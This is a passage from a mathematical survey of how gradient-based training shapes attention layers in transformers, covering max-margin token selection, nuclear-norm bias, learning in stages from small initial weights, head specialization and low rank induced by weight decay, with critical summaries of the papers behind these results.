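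These theorems compare minimizers at different norm limits, and gradient descent need not follow those minimizers. In simulations, gradient descent on $W$ aligned with the Frobenius-norm solution, while gradient descent on $K$ and $Q$ aligned with the nuclear-norm solution. Tarzanagh and colleagues left a proof for gradient descent on separate $K$ and $Q$ as an open problem.

### Separate keys and queries under gradient flow

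Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, proved the nuclear-norm result for gradient flow in special cases. They first restricted $K$ and $Q$ to diagonal matrices with entries $k_j$ and $q_j$. The key-query matrix is then diagonal with entries $\beta_j=k_jq_j$, as in a two-layer diagonal linear network, and its nuclear norm is the $\ell_1$ norm of $\beta$. The constraints become

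$$\beta^\top B_{it}\ge1,\qquad B_{it}=z_i\odot(x_{i,\mathrm{opt}}-x_{it}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

In each pair $(k_j,q_j)$, let one number start at zero and the other at $\omega$. Let $G_j$ be the accumulated negative gradient of the loss with respect to $\beta_j$. The formula for diagonal networks in regression then carries over, up to constants:

$$\beta_j=\tfrac12\omega^2\sinh(2G_j).$$

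The softmax affects only the $G_j$.

The rest of the proof checks the optimality conditions for the smallest $\ell_1$ norm:

1. If all non-optimal tokens in an input have the same score, the negative gradient is always a combination of the vectors $B_{it}$ with positive coefficients. The accumulated vector $G$ is then such a combination too.
2. As $\beta$ grows, $\log|\beta_j|$ is close to $2|G_j|$. Every coordinate that keeps a nonzero share of $\beta$ has $|G_j|\approx\frac12\log\|\beta\|$, and no coordinate can have a much larger $|G_j|$.
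3. Dividing $G$ by $\frac12\log\|\beta\|$ thus gives $1$ or $-1$ where the limit of $\beta$ is nonzero and a number between $-1$ and $1$ elsewhere. Vectors of this form are the subgradients of the $\ell_1$ norm, which replace its gradient at points with zero entries.
4. Tokens whose lead stays above the minimum receive exponentially less attention, so their share of $G$ vanishes.

Because the $\ell_1$ problem is convex, these conditions guarantee a global minimum.

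Consider one input with query $(1,1)$ and two tokens that differ by $(1,2)$. The constraint $\beta_1+2\beta_2\ge1$ and the two solutions are the same as in the earlier comparison of fully connected and diagonal classifiers. Directly training the diagonal of $W$ leads to the direction of $(0.2,0.4)$, the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, and training $k$ and $q$ leads to the direction of $(0,0.5)$, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The formula for $\beta_j$ also shows how far training has progressed when attention appears to have converged. The table gives $\beta_2/\beta_1$ when the optimal token's attention weight reaches two levels.

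| what trains | weight 0.99 | weight 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| diagonal of $W$, from zero | 2 | 2 |
| $k$ and $q$, with $\omega=1$ | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| $k$ and $q$, with $\omega=0.01$ | 303 | 525 |

As with diagonal classifiers, the ratio for separate $k$ and $q$ goes to infinity for any $\omega$, but in a training run of ordinary length the bias is strong only if the initial weights are small.

Besides equal non-optimal scores, Sheen and colleagues assumed an exponential loss, that $\beta$ divided by its margin converges, and that the initial loss is no higher than that of a model that selects the optimal token in every input except one. Since the loss can only fall, this last condition ensures that no input ends up with attention on the wrong tokens. The condition can be demanding. For five inputs with five tokens each, with uniform initial attention and the same score gap in every input, the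 optimal score must exceed the others by about 8. When the number of inputs $n$ is large, the required gap grows roughly like $T\log n$, where $T$ is the number of tokens per input.

For general matrices, Sheen and colleagues required the initial weights to align with the data:

$$K=U_K\Lambda_KV^\top,\qquad Q=U_Q\Lambda_QV^\top .$$

Here $\Lambda_K$ and $\Lambda_Q$ are diagonal, and $U_K$, $U_Q$ and $V$ are orthogonal. Each optimal token must point in the direction of a column of $U_K$, and its query in the direction of the matching column of $U_Q$. The optimal tokens of different inputs must also be orthogonal to each other, as must the queries. Each query must be parallel to its optimal token, and the other tokens must come in pairs whose components perpendicular to the optimal token cancel. Under these conditions, each gradient points along an optimal token and its query, so the alignment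 lasts throughout training and the diagonal argument applies again.

This second theorem does not distinguish between the two norms, though. Adding the constraints for a pair of tokens cancels the perpendicular components and leaves a lower bound on $x_{i,\mathrm{opt}}^\top Wz_i$ alone. Since the optimal tokens are orthogonal to one another and so are the queries, the matrix that meets each of these bounds exactly and has no other components minimizes both the nuclear and the Frobenius norm. The evidence that gradient flow favors the nuclear norm comes from the diagonal case.

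### Locally optimal tokens

Unequal scores can lead gradient descent to the wrong token. This can happen in the simpler model that *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies, which trains a vector $p$ in place of the query and lets keys and scores vary independently. For example, let $p$ be a single number, and take one input with three tokens.

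| token | key | score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 2 |

The average score under attention is

$$\frac{e^{p}+2e^{-p}}{e^{p}+1+e^{-p}} .$$

It has a minimum of 0.845 at $p=\log(1+\sqrt3)\approx1.005$. With small steps, gradient descent goes to $-\infty$ from any smaller $p$ and selects C, the optimal token, but goes to $+\infty$ from any larger $p$ and selects A. At $p=2$, the attention weights of A, B and C are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Most of the immediate gain there comes from moving attention from B to A, which requires a larger $p$. C has too little weight to reverse this. The best $p$ with $|p|\le R$ is always $-R$, so the path of norm-constrained minimizers selects C wherever gradient descent starts.

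The general definition of local optimality applies to any choice of one token per input. We solve the support-vector problem with the chosen tokens in place of the optimal ones, and call the tokens whose constraints hold with equality the closest competitors. The choice is locally optimal if every chosen token has a higher score than its closest competitors, whatever the scores of more distant tokens. In the example, A is locally optimal because its closest competitor, B, has a lower score.

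For gradient descent on $W$ with a small constant step, Tarzanagh and colleagues proved three results:

- If all non-optimal tokens of an input have the same score, or if every constraint holds with equality at the support-vector solution, then the loss has no stationary point and the norm of $W$ goes to infinity from any start.
- If $W$ starts large enough and close enough to a locally optimal direction, it converges to that direction.
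- It converges to the globally optimal direction if the first gradient, computed at $W=0$, already separates the optimal tokens, the first step is very long, and all later iterates keep these tokens separated by a fixed margin relative to their norm.

The second result shows that the starting point matters, although the paper's concluding discussion describes the bias as independent of initialization. The third result assumes that training stays in the favorable region, which is part of what one would like to prove. For the simpler model, Tarzanagh and colleagues had shown that the direction converges globally only for a single input with equal non-optimal scores.

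Tarzanagh and colleagues also tested how often gradient descent finds the global direction. For each token dimension, they ran 500 random problems with $n=T=5$ and classified each endpoint as globally optimal, locally optimal or neither. The share of globally optimal endpoints approached 100% as the dimension grew, both for $W$ and for separate $K$ and $Q$. In further experiments, gradient descent was more likely to select other tokens when the optimal ones had a small margin or no $W$ could separate them. The tokens it selected instead had a larger margin.

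Higher dimensions help partly because more tokens become closest competitors. If an optimal token is always among the closest competitors of a wrong choice, that choice cannot be locally optimal. Tarzanagh and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent then converges globally for almost all datasets, provided that every constraint holds with equality at the globally optimal solution. In the experiments, gradient descent converged globally more often than this last condition held, so the condition does not appear to be necessary.

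### Global convergence and its speed

*Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves global convergence for many inputs without assuming that the iterates stay in a favorable region. The proof again requires the non-optimal tokens to have equal scores. Tokens must also be nearly orthogonal, except that the optimal tokens of inputs with the same label must be similar. One of the paper's random data models satisfies this condition on the tokens when the dimension is roughly $n^2T^2$ or larger and the optimal tokens carry a strong enough signal. The initial $W$ must be small but can point in any direction.

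Their rate applies to normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(W_t)}{\|\nabla\mathcal L(W_t)\|_F} .$$

Every step has length $\eta$, and its component along the support-vector solution is at least a fixed fraction of $\eta$. The norm of $W_t$ therefore grows in proportion to $t$, and the attention on non-optimal tokens eventually shrinks exponentially. Under ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, the gradient shrinks along with that attention, which slows the growth of the norm.

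To control the direction of the weights, Vasudeva and colleagues sorted the inputs by how well the current direction separates their optimal tokens from the others. Well-separated inputs contribute almost no gradient, so the poorly separated ones dominate the update. This holds only if attention to the optimal tokens in the poorly separated inputs never becomes too small, and they proved that it doesn't. Therefore, once the weights are large, each update's component along the support-vector direction is at least as large as its component along the current weights, up to a relative error that shrinks over time.

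As a result, the cosine of the angle between $W_t$ and the solution differs from 1 by at most a constant times $t^{-3/4}$. The squared distance between two unit vectors is twice this difference, so the distance between the directions shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-3/8}$. The paper also states a rate of $t^{-3/4}$ for the distance itself, but the cosine bound does not imply it. For linear classifiers, normalized gradient descent is known to converge at a rate of about $1/t$. Vasudeva and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient descent with a constant step converges to the same direction under the same conditions, though in their simulations it was much slower than normalized gradient descent.

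They also train the head, for Gaussian data in which optimal tokens have larger norms than the others. The main theorems cover inputs with two tokens and use steps for $W$ whose length shrinks like $1/t$. The norm of $W$ grows only like $\log t$, and the bound on its directional error falls like $1/\log t$ until it reaches a tolerance chosen in advance. The head eventually attains at least about a quarter of the largest possible margin on the optimal tokens. The scores change during training, but the proof shows that the gap between the optimal token's score and the other token's score keeps growing.

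### Learned embeddings

Analyses with fixed token vectors don't explain where useful scores come from. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) trains the embeddings, the vectors that represent vocabulary items. It keeps the output vector $v$ fixed and uses a trainable vector $p$ as the query.

From small random embeddings, attention is nearly uniform and the output is near zero. One gradient step of size $\eta_0$ then changes the embedding of word $s$ by approximately

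$$\frac{\eta_0}{2}\,a_s\,v,$$

where $a_s$ is the number of times $s$ occurs in positive examples minus the number in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens. A word that occurs 30 times in positive reviews and 10 times in negative ones, in a dataset of 20,000 tokens, has $a_s=0.001$. Words that predict the label thus gain useful scores in the first step.

Wu and colleagues then froze the embeddings and trained $p$ by gradient flow. They assumed that each sequence contains exactly one word that occurs only with that sequence's label, and that all other words occur equally often with both labels. The norm of $p$ goes to infinity. If its direction converges, the limit selects every label-specific word and has the largest margin among directions that make the same selection. It may also select some, but not all, of the uninformative words. If selecting only the label-specific words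 gives a clearly larger margin than any other selection, the limit selects only those words.

Unlike the local theorems, this result does not require $p$ to start near its final direction. The first embedding step already gives the label-specific words such high scores that ignoring one would raise the loss, and gradient flow cannot raise the loss. However, the theorem requires embeddings with more than $10^{44}$ entries, even for two sequences of two tokens.

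The experiments used ordinary sizes and trained the embeddings and $p$ to convergence. In IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, words that favored one label more strongly had larger components along $v$ and received higher attention logits. These results support the qualitative picture well outside the theorem's conditions.

Wu and colleagues also place two 2024 papers in the same line of work connecting attention to support-vector problems. Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan studied mirror descent, which generalizes gradient descent by measuring distance differently. Li, Huang and colleagues studied next-token prediction with a single self-attention layer.

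### Copying with squared error

Squared error can produce a margin in attention with fixed values, although it produces none in linear regression, where it has finite minimizers. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) showed this in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* for a retrieval task on sequences of random Gaussian vectors. In the version they analyzed, the last vector is a copy of an earlier one, and the model must output the vector that followed the earlier one.

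Transformers can solve this task with two heads. The first adds information about the preceding token to each position. The second, an induction head, finds the position whose predecessor matches the query and copies its content. Gonon and colleagues fixed the first head and the values, and trained only the key-query matrix of the second. The matching position corresponds to the optimal token.

With high probability over the random data, no finite key-query matrix fits the targets exactly. Attention has to concentrate on the matching position, so the logits must diverge. If the matching position's logit exceeds the largest other logit by $m$, the output error is of order $e^{-m}$ and the squared error is of order $e^{-2m}$. Squared error therefore behaves like an exponential loss with twice the usual exponent. If $\hat W$ is the Frobenius-norm solution of the corresponding support-vector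 problem, the weights should grow like $\frac12\hat W\log t$.

Gonon and colleagues proved convergence to this direction, with this growth rate, for runs in which the loss goes to zero, the squared gradient norms have a finite sum, and certain interactions between tokens in the gradient vanish. They checked these conditions on a representative successful run but did not prove that training satisfies them. In some other configurations, the cosine between $W$ and $\hat W$ generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 before training ended. Slow convergence or a different limit could explain this.

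The result covers only a merged key-query matrix. For separate $K$ and $Q$, Gonon and colleagues suggest a nuclear-norm solution as one possibility but leave the question open.

### Nonlinear heads and more layers

With a nonlinear head, the best attention pattern may involve several tokens. Suppose the head computes $v^\top x-\lambda\|x\|^2$, the correct label is $+1$, and the input has two perpendicular tokens of length 1 with scores 1 and 0 under $v$. For $\lambda=1$, the best attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which require a logit difference of only $\log3\approx1.1$. For $\lambda\le0.5$, the best weights put all attention on the first token.

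Tarzanagh and colleagues proposed that $W$ then has a finite part that sets the proportions among the selected tokens and a growing part that gives these tokens equal logits and separates them from all others with the maximum margin. In experiments with a ReLU head, this description had an average correlation above 0.99 with the trained weights in higher dimensions. However, the calculation took the selected tokens and their proportions from the trained model and excluded runs with attention weights between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. The experiments therefore support the proposed form of $W$ but do not show that one can predict which tokens attention will select.

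Additional layers also complicate the analysis, because the vectors that reach a later attention layer depend on earlier layers. Their scores and the constraints on $W$ therefore change during training even if the final head is fixed. Gonon and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the first of their two layers. When they trained complete transformers on the matching task, both heads formed together during a sudden drop in the loss. Their theorem, which concerns the late stage of training, does not explain this.

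## Learning in stages from small initial weights in attention

The loss also drops suddenly in deep linear networks, where training from small initial weights stays near a saddle point until one component has grown large. An attention head multiplies key, query and value weights, so small initial weights could cause similar plateaus and drops. The analogy is closest for linear attention, which uses the logits as attention weights without a softmax.

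### Linear regression from examples in the input

The standard test task is in-context linear regression. Each input contains $N$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ and a query $x_q$. All targets in one input follow the same linear rule $y_n=w^\top x_n$, but every input has a new random $w$. The model must output $w^\top x_q$. Because $w$ changes between inputs, the model has to infer it from the examples without changing its weights, an ability known as in-context learning.

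Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, analyzed gradient flow on this task with squared error and unlimited training data. Some blocks of the weight matrices start at zero and stay there. The prediction then depends on the examples only through the vector $\beta=\frac1N\sum_ny_nx_n$. They compared two versions of the model:

$$\text{merged: }\ \hat y=\sum_iv_i\,\beta^\top U_ix_q,\qquad\text{separate: }\ \hat y=\sum_iv_i\,(\beta^\top k_i)(q_i^\top x_q).$$

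Here $v_i$ is a number from the value matrix of head $i$, and $U_i$ is a block of its key-query matrix. In the simplest separate version, $k_iq_i^\top$ replaces $U_i$, so each head's key-query matrix has rank one. For long inputs, $\beta$ is close to $\Lambda w$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the $x_n$, so the model is correct when the heads' matrices, weighted by $v_i$, add up to $\Lambda^{-1}$. If there are at least as many heads as input dimensions $D$, the two versions can compute the same functions.

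### One drop or several

The merged version is linear in the $D^2$ products of an entry of $\beta$ and an entry of $x_q$, so it is a two-layer linear network with one output. The only fixed points of gradient flow are zero, which is a saddle point, and the global minima. From small initial weights, the loss stays flat and then drops once. The conservation law for linear networks also forces the matrices $U_i$ of all heads to become nearly parallel.

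The separate version has $2^D$ different functions at which gradient flow can rest. Each corresponds to a subset of the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ that the heads have learned. In simulations from small initial weights, training visited only $D+1$ of these functions. It learned the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue first, then the second, and so on, as deep linear networks do with singular values. After $m$ drops in the loss, a model with long inputs computes approximately

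$$\hat y=w^\top\sum_{d=1}^{m}e_de_d^\top x_q ,$$

where $e_d$ is the $d$-th eigenvector. This is the correct rule applied to the query's projection onto the first $m$ eigenvectors, a method statisticians call principal component regression. With all $D$ eigenvectors it becomes ordinary least squares, which the merged version reaches in a single drop.

The difference comes from what one head can store. In the merged version, once $v_i$ has grown, $U_i$ can learn in every direction. A rank-one head can store only one direction, so the model cannot learn the next one until another head grows from near zero.

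Heads with key-query matrices of rank $R$ fall in between. In simulations with $D=8$, Zhang and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus for $R=1$, four for $R=2$ and two for $R=4$. Each clear plateau ended when a new head's value weight started to grow. The head then learned its other directions with brief plateaus or none, because their gradients contain the value weight, which was already large.

Zhang and colleagues proved which points are fixed points of gradient flow. Their account of the order in which training visits these points relies on simulations and on the assumption that each active head's weights align with one eigenvector and the inactive heads' weights are zero. The resulting equations closely matched the simulated weights.

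The training data can add another stage. When 60% of the training inputs used a fixed rule, the merged version first memorized that rule and later learned to use the examples.

### Two small factors or three

The number of small factors determines how long a plateau lasts. Suppose that near zero the loss falls in proportion to a product of equal factors of size $r$, all starting at $a$. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the product of the others, so for some constant $s$,

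$$\text{two factors: }\ \frac{dr}{dt}=sr,\qquad \text{three factors: }\ \frac{dr}{dt}=sr^2 .$$

With two factors, $r=ae^{st}$ grows from its small initial value $a$ to 1 in time $\frac1s\log\frac1a$. With three, $\frac1r=\frac1a-st$, so this escape from small values takes about $\frac1{sa}$. These escape times are the same as those of linear networks with two and three layers, respectively.

The merged version has two factors, $v_i$ and $U_i$, and $s$ is the Frobenius norm of $\Lambda^2$. The separate version has three factors, and $s=\lambda^2$ for a head aligned with an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues simulated a case with $D=4$, $N=32$ and eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For $a=0.01$, the merged version would escape at $t\approx24$. The table shows the separate version, assuming each head starts aligned with its own eigenvector. The losses in the table come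 from their exact formula for the plateaus.

| eigenvalue | escape time | loss after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 625 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 1,111 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.13 |

The loss starts at 1, and 0.13 remains because 32 examples do not reveal the covariance exactly.

Three factors also separate the stages more clearly than two. When the first head escapes, the second has grown only from 0.01 to 0.023. With two factors and the same values of $s$, it would have reached 0.13.

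The two-factor equation is the linearization of gradient flow around the saddle point. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, give a general bound on how long such an approximation lasts. If training starts at distance $\varepsilon$ from a saddle point and the fastest direction grows like $e^{\mu t}$, the true path differs from the linearized one by at most

$$C\varepsilon^2e^{2\mu t}$$

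for some constant $C$. The distance from the saddle point is itself about $\varepsilon e^{\mu t}$, so the relative error stays small until $t$ approaches $\frac1\mu\log\frac1\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\mu=1$, the distance at $t=4.6$ is about 0.01 and the error is of order 0.0001. By $t=9.2$, both are of order 1, and the linearization is no longer useful. With three factors, all second derivatives vanish at zero. The linearization then predicts no movement at all, and one has to keep the quadratic term.

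The learning dynamics depend on the initialization and optimizer. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that linear attention trained from a small, aligned initialization only rescales features along fixed principal directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that all heads learn at the same time under an idealized version of the Muon optimizer.

### Gradual rank increase with diagonal weights

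Learning in stages can also occur with the softmax and with many layers. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues proved this for diagonal weight matrices in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023). Their theorem covers any network whose output is a smooth function of products $p_i=a_ib_i$ of trainable weights. A transformer has this form if training changes only the attention layers and every head has diagonal key, query, value and output matrices, where the output matrix $O$ acts on the head's weighted average of values.

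Let $g_i$ be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to $p_i$. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=g_ib_i,\qquad\frac{db_i}{dt}=g_ia_i .$$

These equations have the same form as those of a two-layer diagonal linear network, and the nonlinear parts of the transformer affect only the $g_i$. When the weights start at size $\alpha$, training again alternates between long plateaus and short jumps. Each plateau lasts for time of order $\log(1/\alpha)$, until one more product grows to order 1. The active products then move to a new stationary point in a time that does not depend on $\alpha$.

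The theorem describes the limit $\alpha\to0$. In each stage, at most one new product becomes nonzero, so across all heads, at most one key-query or value-output matrix increases in rank, and by at most one. In each head, the value-output matrix must become nonzero before the key-query matrix, because while the value-output matrix is zero, the head's attention has no effect on the output and $g_i$ is zero for all of the head's key-query products.

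The proof linearizes around each stationary point for a time of order $\log(1/\alpha)$ and uses the full nonlinear equations for the jumps. Unlike the theorems on greedy rank growth in matrix factorization, it covers every stage, but it assumes more about the path:

- The next product to become active is unique.
- Each stationary point is a strict local minimum when only the active products can change.
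- Small disturbances do not change where a jump ends.

It also requires smooth activations and excludes cases where the weights grow forever, as they can with cross-entropy. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked the assumptions by training a single diagonal head to imitate another, using sequences of 10 tokens, each with 50 entries. Stages were already visible at $\alpha=0.01$. At much smaller $\alpha$, the weights returned to their previous path after random disturbances.

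They also trained ordinary transformers with Adam, default initial weights, and no weight decay or dropout. The vision transformers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had six layers with eight heads each and were trained for 500 epochs. They trained a larger vision transformer on ImageNet for 360 epochs and the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-103 for three epochs.

Default initial weights are not low-rank, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues measured the stable rank of the change in the key-query and value-output matrices since the start of training. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value. It increased gradually in all these models but stayed small. For the third layer of one model, whose matrices have hundreds of rows and columns, they plotted values between about 1 and 6. Smaller initial weights led to lower stable ranks, as the theory suggests.

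The experiments support a gradual increase in rank more strongly than they support the theorem's discrete steps. Stable rank gives little weight to small singular values. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has rank 101, but its stable rank is 2.

### Outer weights first, then keys and queries

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, found two stages of training in a one-layer transformer with full matrices and a softmax. Their model feeds the attention output into a small network with weights $W_1$ and $w_2$ and classifies each input as $+1$ or $-1$. All weights start at random values with a small scale $\varepsilon$.

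At this scale attention is almost uniform. Let $\bar x$ be the average over all inputs of the label times the input's mean token. Near zero, the exponential loss is approximately $1-E$, where

$$E=w_2^\top W_1V^\top\bar x .$$

The outer weights $V$, $W_1$ and $w_2$ thus form a product of three small factors. The keys and queries affect the loss through a product of these three factors and two more, so $K$ and $Q$ barely change.

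Because there are three factors, the first stage is not a linearization. In suitably scaled time, Chen and Luo showed that

$$\frac{dE}{dt}\ge3E^{4/3},$$

with equality for three equal scalar factors. For almost every random start, $E$ goes to infinity in finite time under the approximate equations. In practice, this means that the weights leave the region near zero after a time of order $1/\varepsilon$, and the approximation stops being valid.

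During this escape, the value matrix condenses, meaning that its dominant parts align with $\bar x$ and it approaches rank one. The proof assumes that certain products of the outer weights already agree in sign. In an experiment, the share of weights meeting this condition approached 100% within 200 steps, but Chen and Luo did not prove that the condition follows from random initialization.

For the second stage, they assumed that the outer weights have almost stopped changing while $K$ and $Q$ are still of some small size $\delta$. Linearizing around the point where $K=Q=0$ gives

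$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=FK,\qquad\frac{dK}{dt}=F^\top Q ,$$

where the matrix $F$ depends on the data and the outer weights. These are the equations of a two-layer linear network near zero. A direction with singular value $s$ grows like $e^{st}$, so both matrices approach rank one if the largest singular value of $F$ is unique.

The theorem describes these linear equations in the limit of infinite time, but in the real network they hold only for a time of order $\log(1/\delta)$. If the two largest singular values are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the second direction is still about $\delta^{1-s_2/s_1}$ times as large as the first by then. For $\delta=0.001$, this is 3% if $s_2$ is half of $s_1$, but 50% if $s_2$ is 90% of $s_1$. A unique largest singular value therefore does not guarantee nearly rank-one matrices at practical initialization scales.

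Chen and Luo saw both stages in a one-layer model trained on synthetic data and in a two-layer transformer without layer normalization trained on WikiText. The outer weights condensed first, and then the loss reached a plateau and the effective rank of keys and queries fell sharply. On the synthetic data, they used AdamW, an adaptive optimizer with weight decay, so the results agree with the theory on the order of events but not on the predicted rates.

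The softmax explains this sequence. When $K=Q=0$, a softmax head still outputs the average of its values, so the outer weights can learn while $K$ and $Q$ are still zero. A linear attention head outputs zero there, so its key, query and value weights have to grow together. If $\bar x=0$, however, the average of the tokens contains no information about the label at this order of approximation, and the first stage does not occur as described.

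### Attention that focuses and then spreads out

In a language model, the average token mostly reflects how often each token occurs. Chen and colleagues studied the effect of these frequencies on attention, using sequences in which the next token repeats the current one with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise, it comes from a fixed distribution $\pi$ in which one token is more common than the rest. Their one-layer transformer has trainable embeddings, keys, queries and output weights, but no separate value matrix. All weights start at scale $\varepsilon$. They analyzed four stages:

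1. **Condensation.** Near zero, embeddings and output weights form a product of two factors, so they grow exponentially and approach rank one. Each token's embedding becomes proportional to its frequency. Keys and queries stay small. The linearization lasts for a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.
2. **Focus.** The next saddle point is a model that predicts the frequencies $\pi$ whatever the input. Here the keys and queries have one growing direction. The attention logit between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes proportional to $\pi_i\pi_j$, so every token attends more to the common one. If training comes within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of this saddle point, the linearization again lasts for a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.
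3. **Dilution.** As attention changes, it pushes the embedding of the common token and those of the rare tokens in opposite directions. In the experiments, the rare tokens' embeddings shrank. This reduces their logits, and they attend less to the common token.
4. **A new direction.** If all rare tokens have exactly the same frequency, training can get stuck at a point where the linearization provides no way to tell them apart. For three tokens, a small difference $\delta$ between the rare frequencies creates a new growing direction with a rate of order $\delta$.

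In the second stage, attention goes entirely to the common token only if keys and queries become infinitely large in the direction the linearization identifies. The linearization fails before then, so the result shows that attention tends toward the common token, but not that training must put all attention there.

The theory of the transitions between stages is also incomplete. The analysis of the second stage assumes that training arrives near the corresponding saddle point, which Chen and colleagues observed but did not prove. They suggest that after the fourth stage, the model has learned the most common token and repeats the cycle for the next most common one. The theory covers only one cycle, but the cycle repeated in an experiment with token frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01.

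On WikiText and the children's stories in TinyStories, attention also focused on common tokens and later moved away from them, but the sequence was not identical. In a WikiText example, attention from the word "continue" was first spread out, then focused on whitespace, then spread out again, and finally focused on the word itself.

### From a shared pattern to specialized heads

Attention heads can learn different patterns, but they often begin with the same one. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one-layer transformers to predict tokens that depended on the previous 12 positions. These positions formed three groups of four, and each group influenced the next token by a different amount. At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the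 second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group.

To explain the first phase, Yüksel and colleagues analyzed a regression version with one position per group and attention logits that depend only on position. If all heads start identical and slightly favor the most important position, they converge to it and share its contribution equally. Heads that start within $\varepsilon$ of each other stay within $\varepsilon e^{ct}$ of this common path, for some constant $c$. This guarantee lasts until $t=\frac1{2c}\log\frac1\varepsilon$, when the bound reaches $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The analysis compares the heads with a moving path instead of a fixed saddle point.

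Some difference between the heads is necessary for specialization. In a simplified model whose attention matrices started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical, and the model learned only the first pattern.

For the second phase, Yüksel and colleagues used a simplified system in which one head leaves the common pattern while the others stay. A similar bound shows that the full system remains close to this one for a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. To prove that the departing head learns the second position, they also assumed that the other heads' values adjust instantly, and that the departing head starts with a suitable small displacement and does not return to the first position.

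While the departing head still attends partly to the old position, its new values add an unwanted term to the output. The remaining heads cancel this term by developing values with the opposite sign. A theory that treats each head separately would not predict this cancellation, but Yüksel and colleagues also found it in a simplified transformer trained on the original task.

The softmax makes it hard to leave a pattern. Suppose a head gives the old position attention $1-p$ and the new one $p$, and moving attention to the new position would lower the loss at a fixed rate $b$. The softmax gradient then gives

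$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2b\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

For $b=1$, reaching equal attention takes about 54 units of time starting from $p=0.01$ and 506 from $p=0.001$. The time to escape nearly saturated attention is therefore of order $1/p$, as with three small factors, even though training changes only the logits.

Learning in stages can limit what a model learns from few examples. On smaller datasets, the model with the best validation loss had completed fewer stages and used only the most influential positions. With 600 training sequences, attention concentrated on the first two groups and gave little weight to the third, even after the model had begun to fit noise. Early stopping therefore selects simpler predictors here without a penalty on complexity.

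Factors besides small initial weights can delay specialization. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied heads that must find one informative token among tokens of pure noise. The informative token contains a random combination of hidden directions in a space of dimension $D$. The model averages the outputs of its heads and is trained by stochastic gradient descent with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow.

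If the average signal is not zero, all heads first align with it in a time that does not depend on $D$. The heads separate only after a time of order $\log D$, when they leave a saddle point. The separation time depends on $D$ because a random unit vector has a component of only about $1/\sqrt D$ along any fixed direction. This component grows exponentially and reaches order 1 after a time proportional to $\log\sqrt D$. A large dimension therefore has the same effect as a small initial weight, even when the initial vectors are not short.

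Sagitova and colleagues derived the delay by linearizing around the saddle point, assuming a weak average signal and small initial vectors. They also found the delay in simulations with larger values. With two heads and $D=10{,}000$, the heads began to learn the average direction at time 1 and separated at about time 10.

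## Low rank in full-size transformers and the role of weight decay

Theories of training from small initial weights predict that attention matrices gain rank gradually, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw such growth in transformers trained without weight decay. But developers of large transformers usually add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, decay of strength $\lambda$ has the same effect as adding $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. This term explicitly penalizes large weights, so any low rank it causes is not an implicit bias.

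The architecture also limits the rank of a head's key-query matrix to the number of columns in $K$ and $Q$. In a small GPT-style model, that number might be 64, while the token vectors have 756 entries. Only a reduction below this limit needs further explanation.

### Why decay on keys and queries penalizes the nuclear norm

When decay acts on $K$ and $Q$ separately, training minimizes

$$\mathcal L(KQ^\top)+\frac\lambda2\left(\|K\|_F^2+\|Q\|_F^2\right).$$

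The second term is at least $\lambda\|KQ^\top\|_*$ by the factorization identity for the nuclear norm, with equality when $K^\top K=Q^\top Q$. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald proved in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) that training leads to this equality.

Let $G$ be the gradient of $\mathcal L$ with respect to $W=KQ^\top$. At a stationary point, $\lambda K=-GQ$ and $\lambda Q=-G^\top K$. Multiplying the first equation by $K^\top$ and the transpose of the second by $Q$ gives

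$$\lambda K^\top K=-K^\top GQ=\lambda Q^\top Q .$$

Their first theorem builds on this to show that a pair $(K,Q)$ is a local minimum of the penalized loss exactly when $K^\top K=Q^\top Q$ and $W$ is a local minimum of $\mathcal L(W)+\lambda\|W\|_*$ among matrices within the head's rank limit. Gradient descent may still reach different minima in the two problems.

The second theorem is about the path. Without decay, gradient flow keeps $K^\top K-Q^\top Q$ constant. With decay,

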